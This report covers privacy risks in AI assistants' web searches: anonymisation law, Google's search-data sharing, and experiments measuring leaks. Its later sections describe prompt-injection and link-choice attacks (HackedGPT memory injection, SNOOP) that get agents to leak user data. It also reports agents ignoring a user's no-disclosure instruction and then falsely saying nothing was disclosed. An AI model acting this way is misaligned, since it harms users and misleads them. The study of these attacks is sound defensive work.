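The threshold for choosing the queries is *K* = *d*(1 − ln(2δ/*d*)/ε). With 20 queries per user, e^ε of 10 and δ of one in 100,000, *K* is 140. With one query per user it falls to about 6, but the dataset then contains at most one search from each person. Releasing the counts in step 4 adds to the privacy loss, so the ε for the whole dataset is higher than the one in this formula.

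The attacker with 29 accounts would now learn very little, because the noise might push the phrase above the threshold even if the teacher hadn't searched for it, or keep it below the threshold even if she had. With *K* at 140, 30 searches would almost never be enough anyway.

Rare queries fare even worse here than under Google's rule. If a query occurs once, its publication would reveal that a particular person's data was in the log, so the method has to make that extremely unlikely. No choice of ε gets round this while keeping the protection strong. Differential privacy can therefore produce a useful list of popular searches, but it can't safely publish the long, specific queries that assistants often write. (Adding noise to a live query before sending it is a separate technique with its own costs.)

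### What counts as anonymous in EU law

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company whose search log is truly anonymous can keep it for as long as it likes and need not answer requests to see or delete entries. The definition of "anonymous" therefore matters a good deal.

Data is anonymous if nobody could identify the person it relates to by means "reasonably likely to be used". These include means available to people other than the company holding the data, and whether they are reasonably likely to be used depends partly on cost, time and technology. According to a summary in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice has explained that identification is not reasonably likely where the law prohibits it or where it is impossible in practice, for instance because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. The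 risk of identification must be insignificant in reality, but it need not be zero.

The Court considered the question again on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of these to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

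The Court ruled that coded data is not automatically personal data for everyone who holds it. The same dataset can now be personal for one party and anonymous for another, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The comments might not be personal data for Deloitte if it had no reasonable way of identifying the writers. But they were personal data for the SRB, which therefore had to tell people about Deloitte when it collected the comments.

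Suppose ChatGPT sends the teacher's query to Bing. The query is personal data for OpenAI, which can link it to her account. It is personal data for Microsoft only if Microsoft could reasonably work out who she is. Going by the estimates above, a single query would often be anonymous to Microsoft, but all three together might not be. By the Court's reasoning, OpenAI would have to tell European users that other companies receive their queries, whether or not those companies could identify them. The ruling also gives some support to Brave's argument about the queries in its own logs.

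In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding this approach to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' negotiators removed it in a draft dated 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). In April, a note from the Council of the EU said that most delegations wanted it left out. The draft of 21 May also omitted it, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the package was still before the Council. The definition had therefore not changed, and companies had to rely on the Court's reading of it.

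The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the national regulators meet, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026. The guidelines follow the ruling and would replace an opinion from 2014. The consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

### Google's search data and the chatbot companies

The most detailed official attempt to anonymise a search log comes from competition law. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search data with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymising any personal data in it. Hardly any rivals wanted the dataset that Google began offering in 2024. The European Commission opened a proceeding in January 2026 to specify what Google must do, and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability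 on Android* (2026) confirms that chatbots with a search function can also receive the data.

The decision covers queries that people enter in Google Search, so it probably leaves out most of those that assistants write. Its method would suit either kind of log. Damien Desfontaines, a privacy engineer whom the Commission paid to help design it, blogs as Ted, and explains the method in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors*. It has five steps:

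1. Google removes user identifiers, exact times and other details that could single out a user.
2. It deletes a search if fewer than 50 people in the past year searched for any one of the words in it, or for any full name, address or phone number in it.
3. It deletes the longest 5% of queries in each language. In English the limit falls somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. It replaces the user's location with a region of 150,000 to 800,000 people, and the device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". At least 1,000 signed-in users must share the same region, device type and language. If they don't, Google gives only the country, and if that is still not enough it deletes the search.
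5. It reconnects up to three queries where the user was only refining a search, as with "grand prix" followed by "grand prix attack". The last query usually contains the earlier ones, so connecting them reveals little more.

Desfontaines considers the first step the most important because it splits each person's search history into unlinked queries. If the teacher had typed her three queries into Google, all of them would probably pass the filters, since they are short and use common words. She would be protected because the queries would no longer be linked to each other.

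The minimum of 1,000 users applies to region, device and language, not to the query as a whole. "Lithium pregnant teacher [town]" is short, and at least 50 people a year surely search for each of its words, so it could pass every filter and still describe one woman. The Commission accepts some cases like this. Its technical steps need only ensure that an attacker has no significant chance of finding a chosen person's searches or identifying the person behind a random search, and can't identify large numbers of people by simple methods. Desfontaines says the guarantees of differential privacy would have been largely incompatible with keeping the data useful.

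Google tested the draft rules of April 2026 and said it had re-identified users in less than two hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan can be reversed in two hours* (2026). Desfontaines replies that Google looked for the worst cases, used more resources than a recipient realistically would, and mostly did not check whether its identifications were right. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Google would rather not share the data and Desfontaines helped design the method. Still, the tests exposed some real problems, and the Commission then enlarged the regions, raised the minimum group size and removed advertisements from the data.

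Contracts are meant to deal with the remaining risk. Recipients must keep the data in a separate computing environment and delete it after 13 months. They must not try to identify anyone or combine the data with other datasets, and they may use it only to improve their search services, not to train general-purpose AI models. An independent auditor must approve a recipient's safeguards before the recipient gets any data, and check them at least once a year afterwards.

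These limits matter most for chatbot companies, because they already hold the kind of information that would make re-identification easy. If the teacher discussed lithium with a chatbot and searched for it on Google the same week, the chatbot's owner could compare its conversations with Google's data. The contract forbids this comparison, but the company would still have both sets of data. Talus (2026), who chairs the EDPB, wrote to the Commission in May that including chatbots would probably affect which means of re-identification were reasonably likely to be used.

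Talus agreed that binding contracts could supplement the technical steps but insisted that they could not make the data anonymous on their own. She also noted that the anonymisation protects only the person who searched. If somebody looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name can stay in the data, and the GDPR still applies to it. She warned in her letter that the same measures might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. A search company could not copy the measures and declare its own log anonymous, because no Commission order would impose the contracts and audits on it.

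Peter Craddock, a Brussels lawyer, argues in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) that the regulators held the Commission to a looser standard than their July guidelines set for everybody else. In their letter, the regulators had called the data on users' clicks "highly unique" and suggested adding noise to it. The published accounts of the final decision do not mention this.

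Google appealed against the EU's data-sharing order in the EU's courts on 29 September 2026. It objects that the order lacks adequate safeguards and that users have not been told or asked (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). The News International reports in *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) that Google has also asked for a suspension of the order during the appeal. In late October, sharing was still due to begin in January 2027. By then DuckDuckGo, which wants the data, was complaining that nobody independent checks the figures Google reports about its own costs and filters, although recipients of the data must pass outside audits (Rijo, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, 2026).

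## How much private information the searches reveal in experiments

The reporters who identified Thelma Arnold had three months of her searches, but an assistant may send only a handful for one task. To measure how much a few searches reveal, researchers have given AI agents (assistants that carry out a task in several steps) private information about invented companies and people, then checked what the agents sent out for the private details.

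### A test with company files

In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider could work out a company's private facts from an agent's web searches. They wrote 1,001 tasks, each a chain of two to seven questions that build on earlier answers. In 790 of the chains, some answers are in a company's private files and others are on the web. Another 207 need only the files, and four need only the web. The files belong to three invented companies, and a fixed collection of saved pages stands in for the web.

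For each question, the agent plans searches of the files, the web or both. It picks documents to read, then answers or searches again. A second language model acts as the observer. It receives every web query in order, as a search provider might, but not the files, the agent's reasoning or its answers.

One of the companies is a food retailer called Lee's Market. One question is how much its online traffic grew in 2020, and the answer, 15%, is in an internal document. The next question depends on that figure, and might be in which year Instagram's content share was 15%.

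The agent first sends two web queries about Lee's Market's traffic growth in 2020. The figure isn't public, so these searches can't find it, but they show the observer what the agent wants to know. The third query is on a different subject and includes the figure 15%. The observer infers that the agent has found the growth figure and is now using it. The observer can then claim that Lee's Market's online traffic grew by 15% in 2020, although none of the three queries contains that statement.

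### Leakage in six models

To decide what counted as private, the researchers had a model called StepFun-3.5-Flash turn facts from the files into 3,686 questions with short answers. One asks how many job applications Lee's Market received in the second quarter of 2025 (500). They then measured three kinds of leakage:

- Research intent. The observer guesses which questions the agent was working on, and at least one guess must be substantially right.
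- Answers to given questions. The observer sees private questions about the documents that the agent read, and tries to answer them from the web queries alone.
- Unprompted claims. The observer gets no questions and has to state true private facts about the company. This is the most serious kind, because a real observer would not usually have a list of questions to work from.

StepFun-3.5-Flash also acted as the observer and, in separate runs, as the judge of the observer's guesses. The main measure is the share of chains in which at least one answer or claim fully or partly matched a private fact. A partial match might have the right figure but leave out the year. Guessing the research intent does not count towards it.

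The results below are for models with no privacy instructions or privacy training.

| Model | Chains solved | Research intent | Answers (full match) | Unprompted claims (full match) | Any private fact (full or partial match) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7% | 51.1% | 18.7% | 11.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4% | 45.8% | 15.4% | 10.4% | 33.4% |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4% | 53.8% | 17.5% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
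| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4% | 42.2% | 21.8% | 14.6% | 42.9% |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2% | 25.3% | 5.7% | 3.3% | 19.1% |
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 2.3% | 9.7% |

Gemma4-31B-IT solved the most chains and leaked private facts in the fewest, so an agent can do this work without leaking as often as the others did. Chroma Context-1 also had a fairly low leak rate, probably because it solved few chains, and an agent can't put a private figure in a query if it never finds it. A smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, leaked in only 0.7% of chains, but it sent an average of just 0.3 web queries per chain and solved 7.4% of the chains.

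### Why a second evaluator found more leaks

Gurung and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as both observer and judge. On the same queries, generated by Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 of the chains, StepFun found a private fact in 38.3% of the chains and Opus in 52.0%.

| What leaked | StepFun-3.5-Flash | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Research intent | 51.3% | 96.3% |
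| Answers (full match) | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| Unprompted claims (full match) | 11.7% | 23.0% |
| Any private fact (full or partial match) | 38.3% | 52.0% |

The researchers do not explain the difference. The two models did about equally well when they had a list of private questions, but Opus did much better than the other model when they had to work out for themselves what the queries revealed. Opus may be better at this kind of inference, or it may accept looser matches when judging claims. The experiment can't show which is true, because each model judged its own guesses.

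If Opus is better at guessing private information from searches, people could infer more from the same stored query log as models improve. That would be a reason to delete logs sooner.

Nobody checked either evaluation's judgments against human judgments. StepFun, one of the six models tested, had also generated the list of private facts that both evaluators used.

### Leaking a topic and leaking a fact

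A query can reveal what somebody is interested in without revealing what they know. In another chain, about a healthcare company called MediConn Solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct searched for "MediConn Solutions cloud migration announcement Q1 2025 infrastructure percentage". The observer could tell that the agent was looking for how much of MediConn's computing had moved to the cloud, but not that the answer was 70%, so the researchers recorded only a leak of research intent.

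The same model also sent the query "MediConn system enhancements consultation time reduction 15% announcement year", which includes the private 15% figure. The observer claimed that an improved knowledge management system had cut MediConn's consultation times by 15%, and the judge confirmed the match.

By Opus's count, nearly every query stream revealed at least part of the topic, and about half revealed a private fact. For a company, the topic may be harmless, as cloud migration probably is, or it may itself be the secret, as in Microsoft's example of the planned Fabrikam acquisition.

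The topic of a personal search is often itself private, as in the teacher's query about lithium. This experiment's main measure leaves out research intent, so it would miss much of what people want to keep private when they ask about health, money or relationships.

### How far these rates apply elsewhere

Gurung and colleagues designed the tasks to make leaks likely. They had tried existing research tasks about the same companies, such as how Lee's Market could use a food safety regulation to win customers' trust. An agent could do these by searching the files and the web separately, without using private facts in its web searches. So the researchers wrote questions that needed a private fact in the web search, and rejected a question if a model's sample searches for it left that fact out.

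Ordinary office questions would therefore probably leak less often, but some have the same structure, such as the request to Copilot for public information about the user's manager.

The observer also had an easier job than a real search provider would, because it saw every query in order and knew that they all belonged to one task. The researchers describe this as close to an upper bound on leakage, and did not test an observer that saw only some of the queries or saw them mixed with other people's. An assistant provider can create those conditions by splitting queries among several search providers and removing identifiers.

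However, mixing the queries might help less than one would hope. Qwen3-4B-Instruct named the company in 42.9% of the web queries it wrote. A search provider could search a large log for the name and regroup many of a company's queries without an account number or IP address.

The 34.0% figure comes from 344 chains about a single invented company, so a different set of files might give a different rate. The judge also compared the observer's guesses with only about three facts per document, so anything else a query revealed generally did not count.

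Most of the agents were small or mid-sized, with 4 to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use more capable models, and it is hard to say whether those would leak more or less. The results for Gemma4-31B-IT suggest that a better model can leak less, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked more after the researchers trained it only to solve more chains.

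### Oversharing on shopping sites

The company tasks required an agent to use private facts, though not to send them out. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) studied what it calls oversharing, in which agents disclose details they had no need to use. It tested web agents, which operate a browser for the user, on 180 shopping tasks on the live Amazon and eBay sites.

For each task, the researchers invented a user with ten personal attributes and marked which ones the task required. For example, when one user wants affordable glucose test strips, her type 2 diabetes is relevant but her divorce is not. The agent received the attributes in a chat history, a forwarded email or an ordinary request. The researchers ran every task with three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) in each of two agent programs, Browser-Use and AutoGen, for 1,080 runs in total.

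They divided oversharing by channel (what the agent types or what it does on the page) and by whether the detail is stated or has to be inferred:

| Channel | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Searches for "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" | Searches for "blood glucose for single mom" |
| Behaviour | Clicks a filter labelled "Recently Divorced" | Scrolls through party supplies for single mothers |

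The shopping site can see both channels. A search provider that receives a chat assistant's queries sees only the content, unless it also runs the pages the assistant visits.

The researchers say that behaviour reveals five times as much as content. This figure comes from explicit oversharing by GPT-4o on Amazon with Browser-Use, and the other results for the same model and program are quite different:

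| GPT-4o with Browser-Use | Content | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, explicit | 182 | 905 |
| Amazon, implicit | 325 | 45 |
| eBay, explicit | 58 | 28 |
| eBay, implicit | 62 | 58 |

On Amazon, the agent's behaviour gave away slightly less than twice as much as its typing once implicit cases are included. On eBay, the agent gave away more by typing. With AutoGen on eBay, explicit leaks through behaviour again outnumbered those through typing, by 342 to 46. Typed searches are therefore a larger part of the problem than the fivefold figure suggests.

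These figures are totals of disclosure events, so a detail that the agent disclosed at ten different steps counts ten times. The 182 explicit content events occurred over 90 tasks, or about two per task. Events are also not weighted by sensitivity, so disclosing a packaging preference counts as much as disclosing a divorce.

The researchers' sample queries suggest that much of the oversharing was fairly mild. For the test strips, GPT-4o searched for "glucose test strips", and the other two models added only a quantity. When a user who had mentioned scents wanted eco-friendly cleaning supplies, o3 added "lavender or eucalyptus" to the search. Roh and colleagues note that in these examples the models kept unneeded health information out of the queries but included lifestyle preferences.

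Some of the labels are debatable too. In one prompt the user says she really wants test strips with Bluetooth, but the researchers class this preference as irrelevant because she asks for affordable strips that work with standard meters. Searching for Bluetooth strips could be a reasonable way for an agent to do what she asked.

The agents did not need most of the irrelevant details. When the researchers removed them from the prompts, the success rate rose by up to 17.9 percentage points and fell in only one setting, by 3.3 points. When the researchers instead told the agent to ignore irrelevant information, in a small test with 13 invented users, the oversharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%, perhaps because the instruction drew the model's attention to those details.

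### Consumer assistants and the strongest models

There appears to be no published measurement from 2026 of how often a consumer chat assistant puts private details into its search queries. Roh and colleagues examined three commercial web agents (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Brave's AI browsing) only qualitatively, and report that the agents varied widely in how well they protected privacy. Three of the four researchers worked at Brave during the study, one of them as an intern.

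*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how much private information the searches reveal. It uses 171,264 conversations donated by 613 recruited users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested copies of their own data under the GDPR. The conversations include many of the queries that the assistants sent.

ChatGPT searched the web in about 6% of its turns and Claude in under 3%. When the assistants did search, they often sent several queries:

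| Assistant | Average queries per prompt, when searching |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.07 |
| Claude | 1.80 |
| Grok | 4.55 |
| DeepSeek | 2.63 |

About 80% of the terms in the first round of queries appeared in the conversation history, and about 30% in the user's latest message (a term can appear in both). Later queries were more specific about dates, places and names. These results confirm that assistants in real use take words from earlier in the conversation and narrow their searches as they go, both of which would expose the teacher. But Amani and colleagues did not count how many queries contained private details, and they can't publish the donated conversations for other researchers to check.

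*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) reports personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million donated ChatGPT messages. The share of search queries with personal information could be much lower, because assistants search more often on some subjects than on others. In Amani and colleagues' data, for example, travel questions led to a search more often than health questions.

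Tests of the strongest models have looked at ways of disclosing information other than searches. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 936 office tasks in simulated versions of applications such as Gmail and Google Docs, checking whether they passed private details to people who should not have them. When asked to send a hiring manager an update on a candidate, an agent running GPT-6 Astra included a confidential background check. The share of tasks with a leak ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

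These rates are high partly because the researchers worded the tasks to encourage leaks, for instance by asking for a briefing that the recipient could understand without other documents. As on the shopping sites, the agents were more careful with obviously sensitive information, leaking credit card details in 17.1% of cases on average and personal preferences in 84.7%. Even so, the results give little reason to assume that a stronger model will keep private details out of its searches.

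*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, using accounts for invented people. In one trial, Gemini put remembered details into emails to an outside recipient, with a leakage rate of 31.9%. All five assistants could still disclose some personal details after the researchers deleted the assistants' memories. The study did not cover web searches, but ChatGPT can use its memory when it writes a search query, so deleting a diagnosis from memory may not keep it out of later searches.

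## Leaks that hostile web pages provoke

The agents in these experiments leaked private details without anyone trying to make them, but the author of a web page can also provoke a leak deliberately. What an assistant has just read affects what it searches for or opens next, so the page's author has some influence over its next request. The author might get the assistant to put private text into that request, or might offer it several links and see which one it opens.

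### Instructions hidden in a page

A language model receives the user's messages and the text of web pages together, and it can't always tell which parts are instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts text in a web page or file that the assistant mistakes for an instruction. Suppose the teacher asks about lithium and her assistant opens a page containing such text. The assistant might mention her pregnancy and her town in its next search, or include them in the address of the next page it requests. Websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out, so the attacker could read her details in the log. She might not notice, because an assistant can load pages and images in the background.

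This attack works only on an assistant that holds private information, reads text written by strangers and can send requests to the outside world. A chat assistant with memory and web search normally does all three. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three.

*Silent Egress* (2026) tested the attack on an agent in a local setup and reports that it made the agent send an unwanted request about 89% of the time. Safety checks on the agent's answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the answer looked normal and the leak was in the request.

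Commercial assistants do much better. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), ChatGPT leaked nothing in 48 valid trials, while a model accessed through the developer interface leaked up to 100% of the time. The researchers could not tell which part of the product made the difference. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted attacks in all 129 of its browser test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8. Willison says of such figures that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker can keep looking for an attack that works.

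Attacks on the open web seem fairly crude so far. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known kinds of prompt injection. It mostly found what seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. But malicious examples rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google's search left social media for a later study and, because it looked for known attacks, would tend to miss new ones.

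### Keeping memories away from the browser

*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, explains that ChatGPT kept private information away from web pages by using a second model, SearchGPT, to open them. SearchGPT had no access to the user's saved memories or conversation. In one test, the researchers saved a memory requesting emojis in every answer, and SearchGPT did not follow it.

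The separation limits what a page can steal. Even if a page takes complete control of SearchGPT, that model doesn't have the user's diagnosis or home town to send. This protection mattered a good deal, because Tenable found ChatGPT extremely susceptible to prompt injection while browsing.

However, SearchGPT passes what it has read to the main model, which has the user's memories and the conversation. Tenable showed that this output could include instructions from a page and that ChatGPT might then follow them. An attacker could use this to obtain the user's memories and add a new memory that made the leak continue in later chats. The hostile text could be in a reader's comment on an ordinary blog, so avoiding suspicious sites would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

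The separation doesn't protect search queries either, because the main model writes them and can use memories to do so, as in OpenAI's example of the vegan in San Francisco.

Tenable had sent OpenAI the details of the memory problem in December 2024. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* records that the firm had asked OpenAI for an update six times by mid-March 2025 and that there was still no fix at publication. In November, Tenable said it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the weaknesses it had found, but that several could still be exploited with GPT-5.

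### Checking what leaves

OpenAI has put more of its effort into checking what ChatGPT sends out. It first added a check on web addresses in December 2023, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, and tightened it in 2025. Under the current rule, which OpenAI explained in January 2026, ChatGPT can automatically open an address that is in OpenAI's index of public web addresses. A crawler collects these addresses without access to anyone's conversations. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different site or shows the user a warning first.

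An address that the crawler found independently is unlikely to contain the teacher's details. The rule is also stricter than a list of trusted sites, because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses. OpenAI says the rule covers only leaks through the address itself and doesn't make a page's contents trustworthy.

A search query is harder to check than an address, because the assistant has usually just written it and it is supposed to contain details from the conversation. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes Safe Url, a safeguard meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tries another way. Safe Url also covers searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's mode for long investigations. But a legitimate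 search for "lithium first trimester risks" also sends information from the conversation to a third party. Blocking every such query would keep the teacher from getting her answer, and if ChatGPT asked her to confirm each one, she might soon approve them without reading.

OpenAI doesn't rely on filtering incoming pages because it considers a well-written injection about as hard to detect as a lie. It cites a 2025 attack, hidden in an email, that worked in half of the tests.

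Anthropic, too, restricts which addresses its assistant can open. Willison (2026) explains that Claude's page-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul found that a hostile site could use such links to learn a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories, by observing which links Claude followed. Anthropic said it already knew of the problem, and stopped the tool from following links on those pages. Embrace The Red notes that ChatGPT's choice among approved addresses can still reveal some information.

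### When the choice of link reveals the purpose

Paul's site had to deceive Claude into following instructions, but an assistant can also reveal private information about its user without any instruction, by opening the most relevant link. The shopping agents that Roh and colleagues tested similarly clicked on filters that matched the user's private details.

In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would do this against the user's wishes. Each agent learned a private fact on one invented website and then did a task on another. In one case, the agent saw that the user belonged to a trade union and then had to register them for a community event. It could register them through one of several organisations, including the union, or without naming any. The user had told it not to reveal personal details to any website. Agents that knew of the membership still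 registered through the matching organisation in 90.3% of these sessions.

Across 7,630 sessions with six models, agents chose the option that revealed the private fact 61.1% of the time, although a general option was always available. When they held a different fact, they chose the same option only 1.2% of the time, so a preference for certain options can't explain the result. They revealed the user's bank or health provider much less often. In 34.5% of the sessions with a leak, the agent then told the user that it had disclosed nothing personal. Shahriar and colleagues used simple invented sites and kept the agent's full history in view throughout, so the rates could differ on real sites.

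*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called SNOOP that exploits this habit. A link on an ordinary page leads the assistant to the attacker's site, which offers reading on several subjects, records which one the assistant opens, and then offers narrower subjects within it. The assistant helping the teacher might go from health to pregnancy to psychiatric medicines. None of these requests needs to contain anything she wrote. Unlike an internet provider analysing traffic, the attacker doesn't need access to the network.

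The researchers ran SNOOP against four agents (Codex, OpenHands, IterResearch and Open Deep Research), each with three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used 500 questions from the StackExchange advice sites and 378 turns of dialogue from 26 personas. For the questions, the attacker tried to recover the main concepts, such as "insulin resistance". For the personas, it tried to build a profile of facts such as their location and occupation.

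The study scores the attacker with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the true facts that the attacker finds. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 means the attacker found every answer and made no wrong guesses. The score is low if the attacker misses most of the answers or if most of its guesses are wrong, so an attacker can't do well by guessing everything. A near miss gets half a point, such as "endocrine disease" when the answer is type 2 diabetes.

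SNOOP averaged 0.89 for the questions' concepts and 0.80 for the profiles, and needed only six or seven rounds of links per question. The 0.89 excludes the 6% of attempts that gave the attacker no usable information. To check that the information came from the agent's choices, the researchers replaced those choices with random ones in a test on Codex, and the score fell from 0.81 to 0.10. The attack left the agents' answers nearly as complete as before, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

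The study's main weakness is that the researchers made sure the agents would come across the attacker's link. They put it on 2,600 pages that agents had opened early in trial runs, whereas a real attacker would first have to get a link onto pages that people's assistants read. Claude's new rule against following links from opened pages should block this route, and OpenAI's index should make it harder, but Liang and colleagues tested neither. With a hosted assistant, the attacker wouldn't see the user's IP address, but a profile with a town, a job and a health condition might still identify the person through the mosaic effect.

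### Why checking the text doesn't help

Liang and colleagues tried four existing defences against SNOOP:

| Defence | How it works |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text from web pages so that the model treats it as untrusted |
| Firewalls | Removes suspicious text from incoming pages and unnecessary private details from outgoing requests |
| Task Shield | Allows only actions that contribute to the user's task |
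| Fides | Labels information as confidential or public and checks outgoing actions against the labels |

None of them lowered the attacker's score by more than 0.03. They are designed to catch hostile instructions, private text or actions that don't serve the user, and SNOOP doesn't need any of these. When the teacher's assistant opens a page about psychiatric medicines, it is doing what she asked. The request contains only an address that the attacker wrote, so a filter that scanned all of it would not find her diagnosis.

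The researchers also tried to make the same agents send out a private text directly, which worked in only 0.38% of attempts. The two results aren't fully comparable, because a direct attempt counted only if the complete text arrived word for word. An assistant can still reveal a good deal through its choice of what to read, even if it almost never sends the private text itself.

### Fetching every page and choosing in private

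The researchers' own remedy is selection-obfuscated retrieval (SOR). When the assistant reaches a page with links, SOR downloads everything the page links to, whatever the user asked. The assistant then chooses among the saved copies, so the website can't see which ones it reads. If the assistant needs a page that wasn't saved, SOR requests it along with other pages picked independently of the task, all in random order.

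| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no defence | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Questions, with SOR | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| Profiles, no defence | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Profiles, with SOR | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

(The study averages F1 over individual cases, so the figures don't fit the formula exactly.)

With SOR, the attacker still finds nearly all the true facts, but about seven in ten of its guesses are wrong. The teacher's lithium would probably still be on the attacker's list, among medicines she has never taken. This protects her from a stranger who has only the list. It would protect her less from someone who already suspected she took lithium, or who could use other information about her to rule out the wrong guesses.

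SOR fetches about 28 pages per question instead of 6.5, and websites have to serve the extra requests. The assistant takes about 30% longer to run, and its model processes 10% to 30% more text. The study reports no test against an attacker who knows about SOR and adapts to it.

SOR also works only on page visits, so the search provider still receives the words of every query. Offline search and ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which restricts live browsing, go further by reducing contact with outside sites.

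## Removing private details before the search is sent

A chat assistant can keep private details from a search engine by removing them from the query before sending it. This is a form of data minimisation, a GDPR principle that limits companies to the personal data they need for their purpose. For a search, it means sending only the words needed to find the right pages.

Assistants often send outside tools more private information than the tools need. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B) and recorded what the models sent to tools such as search, weather and maps services. Between 81% and 88% of the calls to these tools contained at least one unnecessary private detail. In one case, a weather service received a street address and the words "cardiology appointment at 2pm", when "Cleveland, OH" would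 have been enough. Every test request included personal information, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

### Deleting names and numbers

The simplest tools look for identifying details and delete them. Email addresses and phone numbers follow fixed patterns, so a program can find them by their format. To find names, it needs a named-entity recogniser, a model trained to spot people, places, organisations, dates and amounts in text. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, uses both methods.

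These tools would find very little to remove from the teacher's three queries. "Lithium first trimester risks" and "teacher pregnancy disclosure rights" contain no name or address. A recogniser would catch the town in the other query, but deleting it would leave "perinatal psychiatrist", which could bring up practices anywhere in the country instead of the local ones she wanted. The search provider would still see her medication, pregnancy and job.

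A sentence such as "I feel dizzy and nauseous in the morning at the 10th week" can be private without containing anything that looks like personal data (Chong, Hou and colleagues, *Casper*, 2024). Casper is a browser extension that checks what a user types before it goes to ChatGPT. It uses fixed patterns and a named-entity recogniser to find personal details, then a small language model inside the browser to spot sensitive topics and warn the user. On 4,000 invented prompts, it identified personal details with 98.5% accuracy and sensitive topics with 89.9%.

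Place names can also reveal more than a location. A search for restaurants near Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, suggests that somebody may be ill. Li and Xu built a filter, also called ToolMinimize, that checks for sensitive places and for professions such as "bankruptcy attorney". It cut their measure of lost privacy by 81% to 92% on live requests from three models, but that measure includes only the details the filter detects. The basic filter found just 43.5% of direct identifiers such as email addresses and phone numbers. Adding a named-entity recogniser raised this to 73.9%.

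### Replacing details with general terms

Software can make a detail less precise instead of deleting it, which is called generalisation. ToolMinimize changes "1275 York Ave, NY 10065" to "New York, NY", which is all a weather service needs. Generalisation works less well when the request depends on the precise detail. In 20 trial runs against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results, and all four failures were map requests from which the filter had removed a necessary address.

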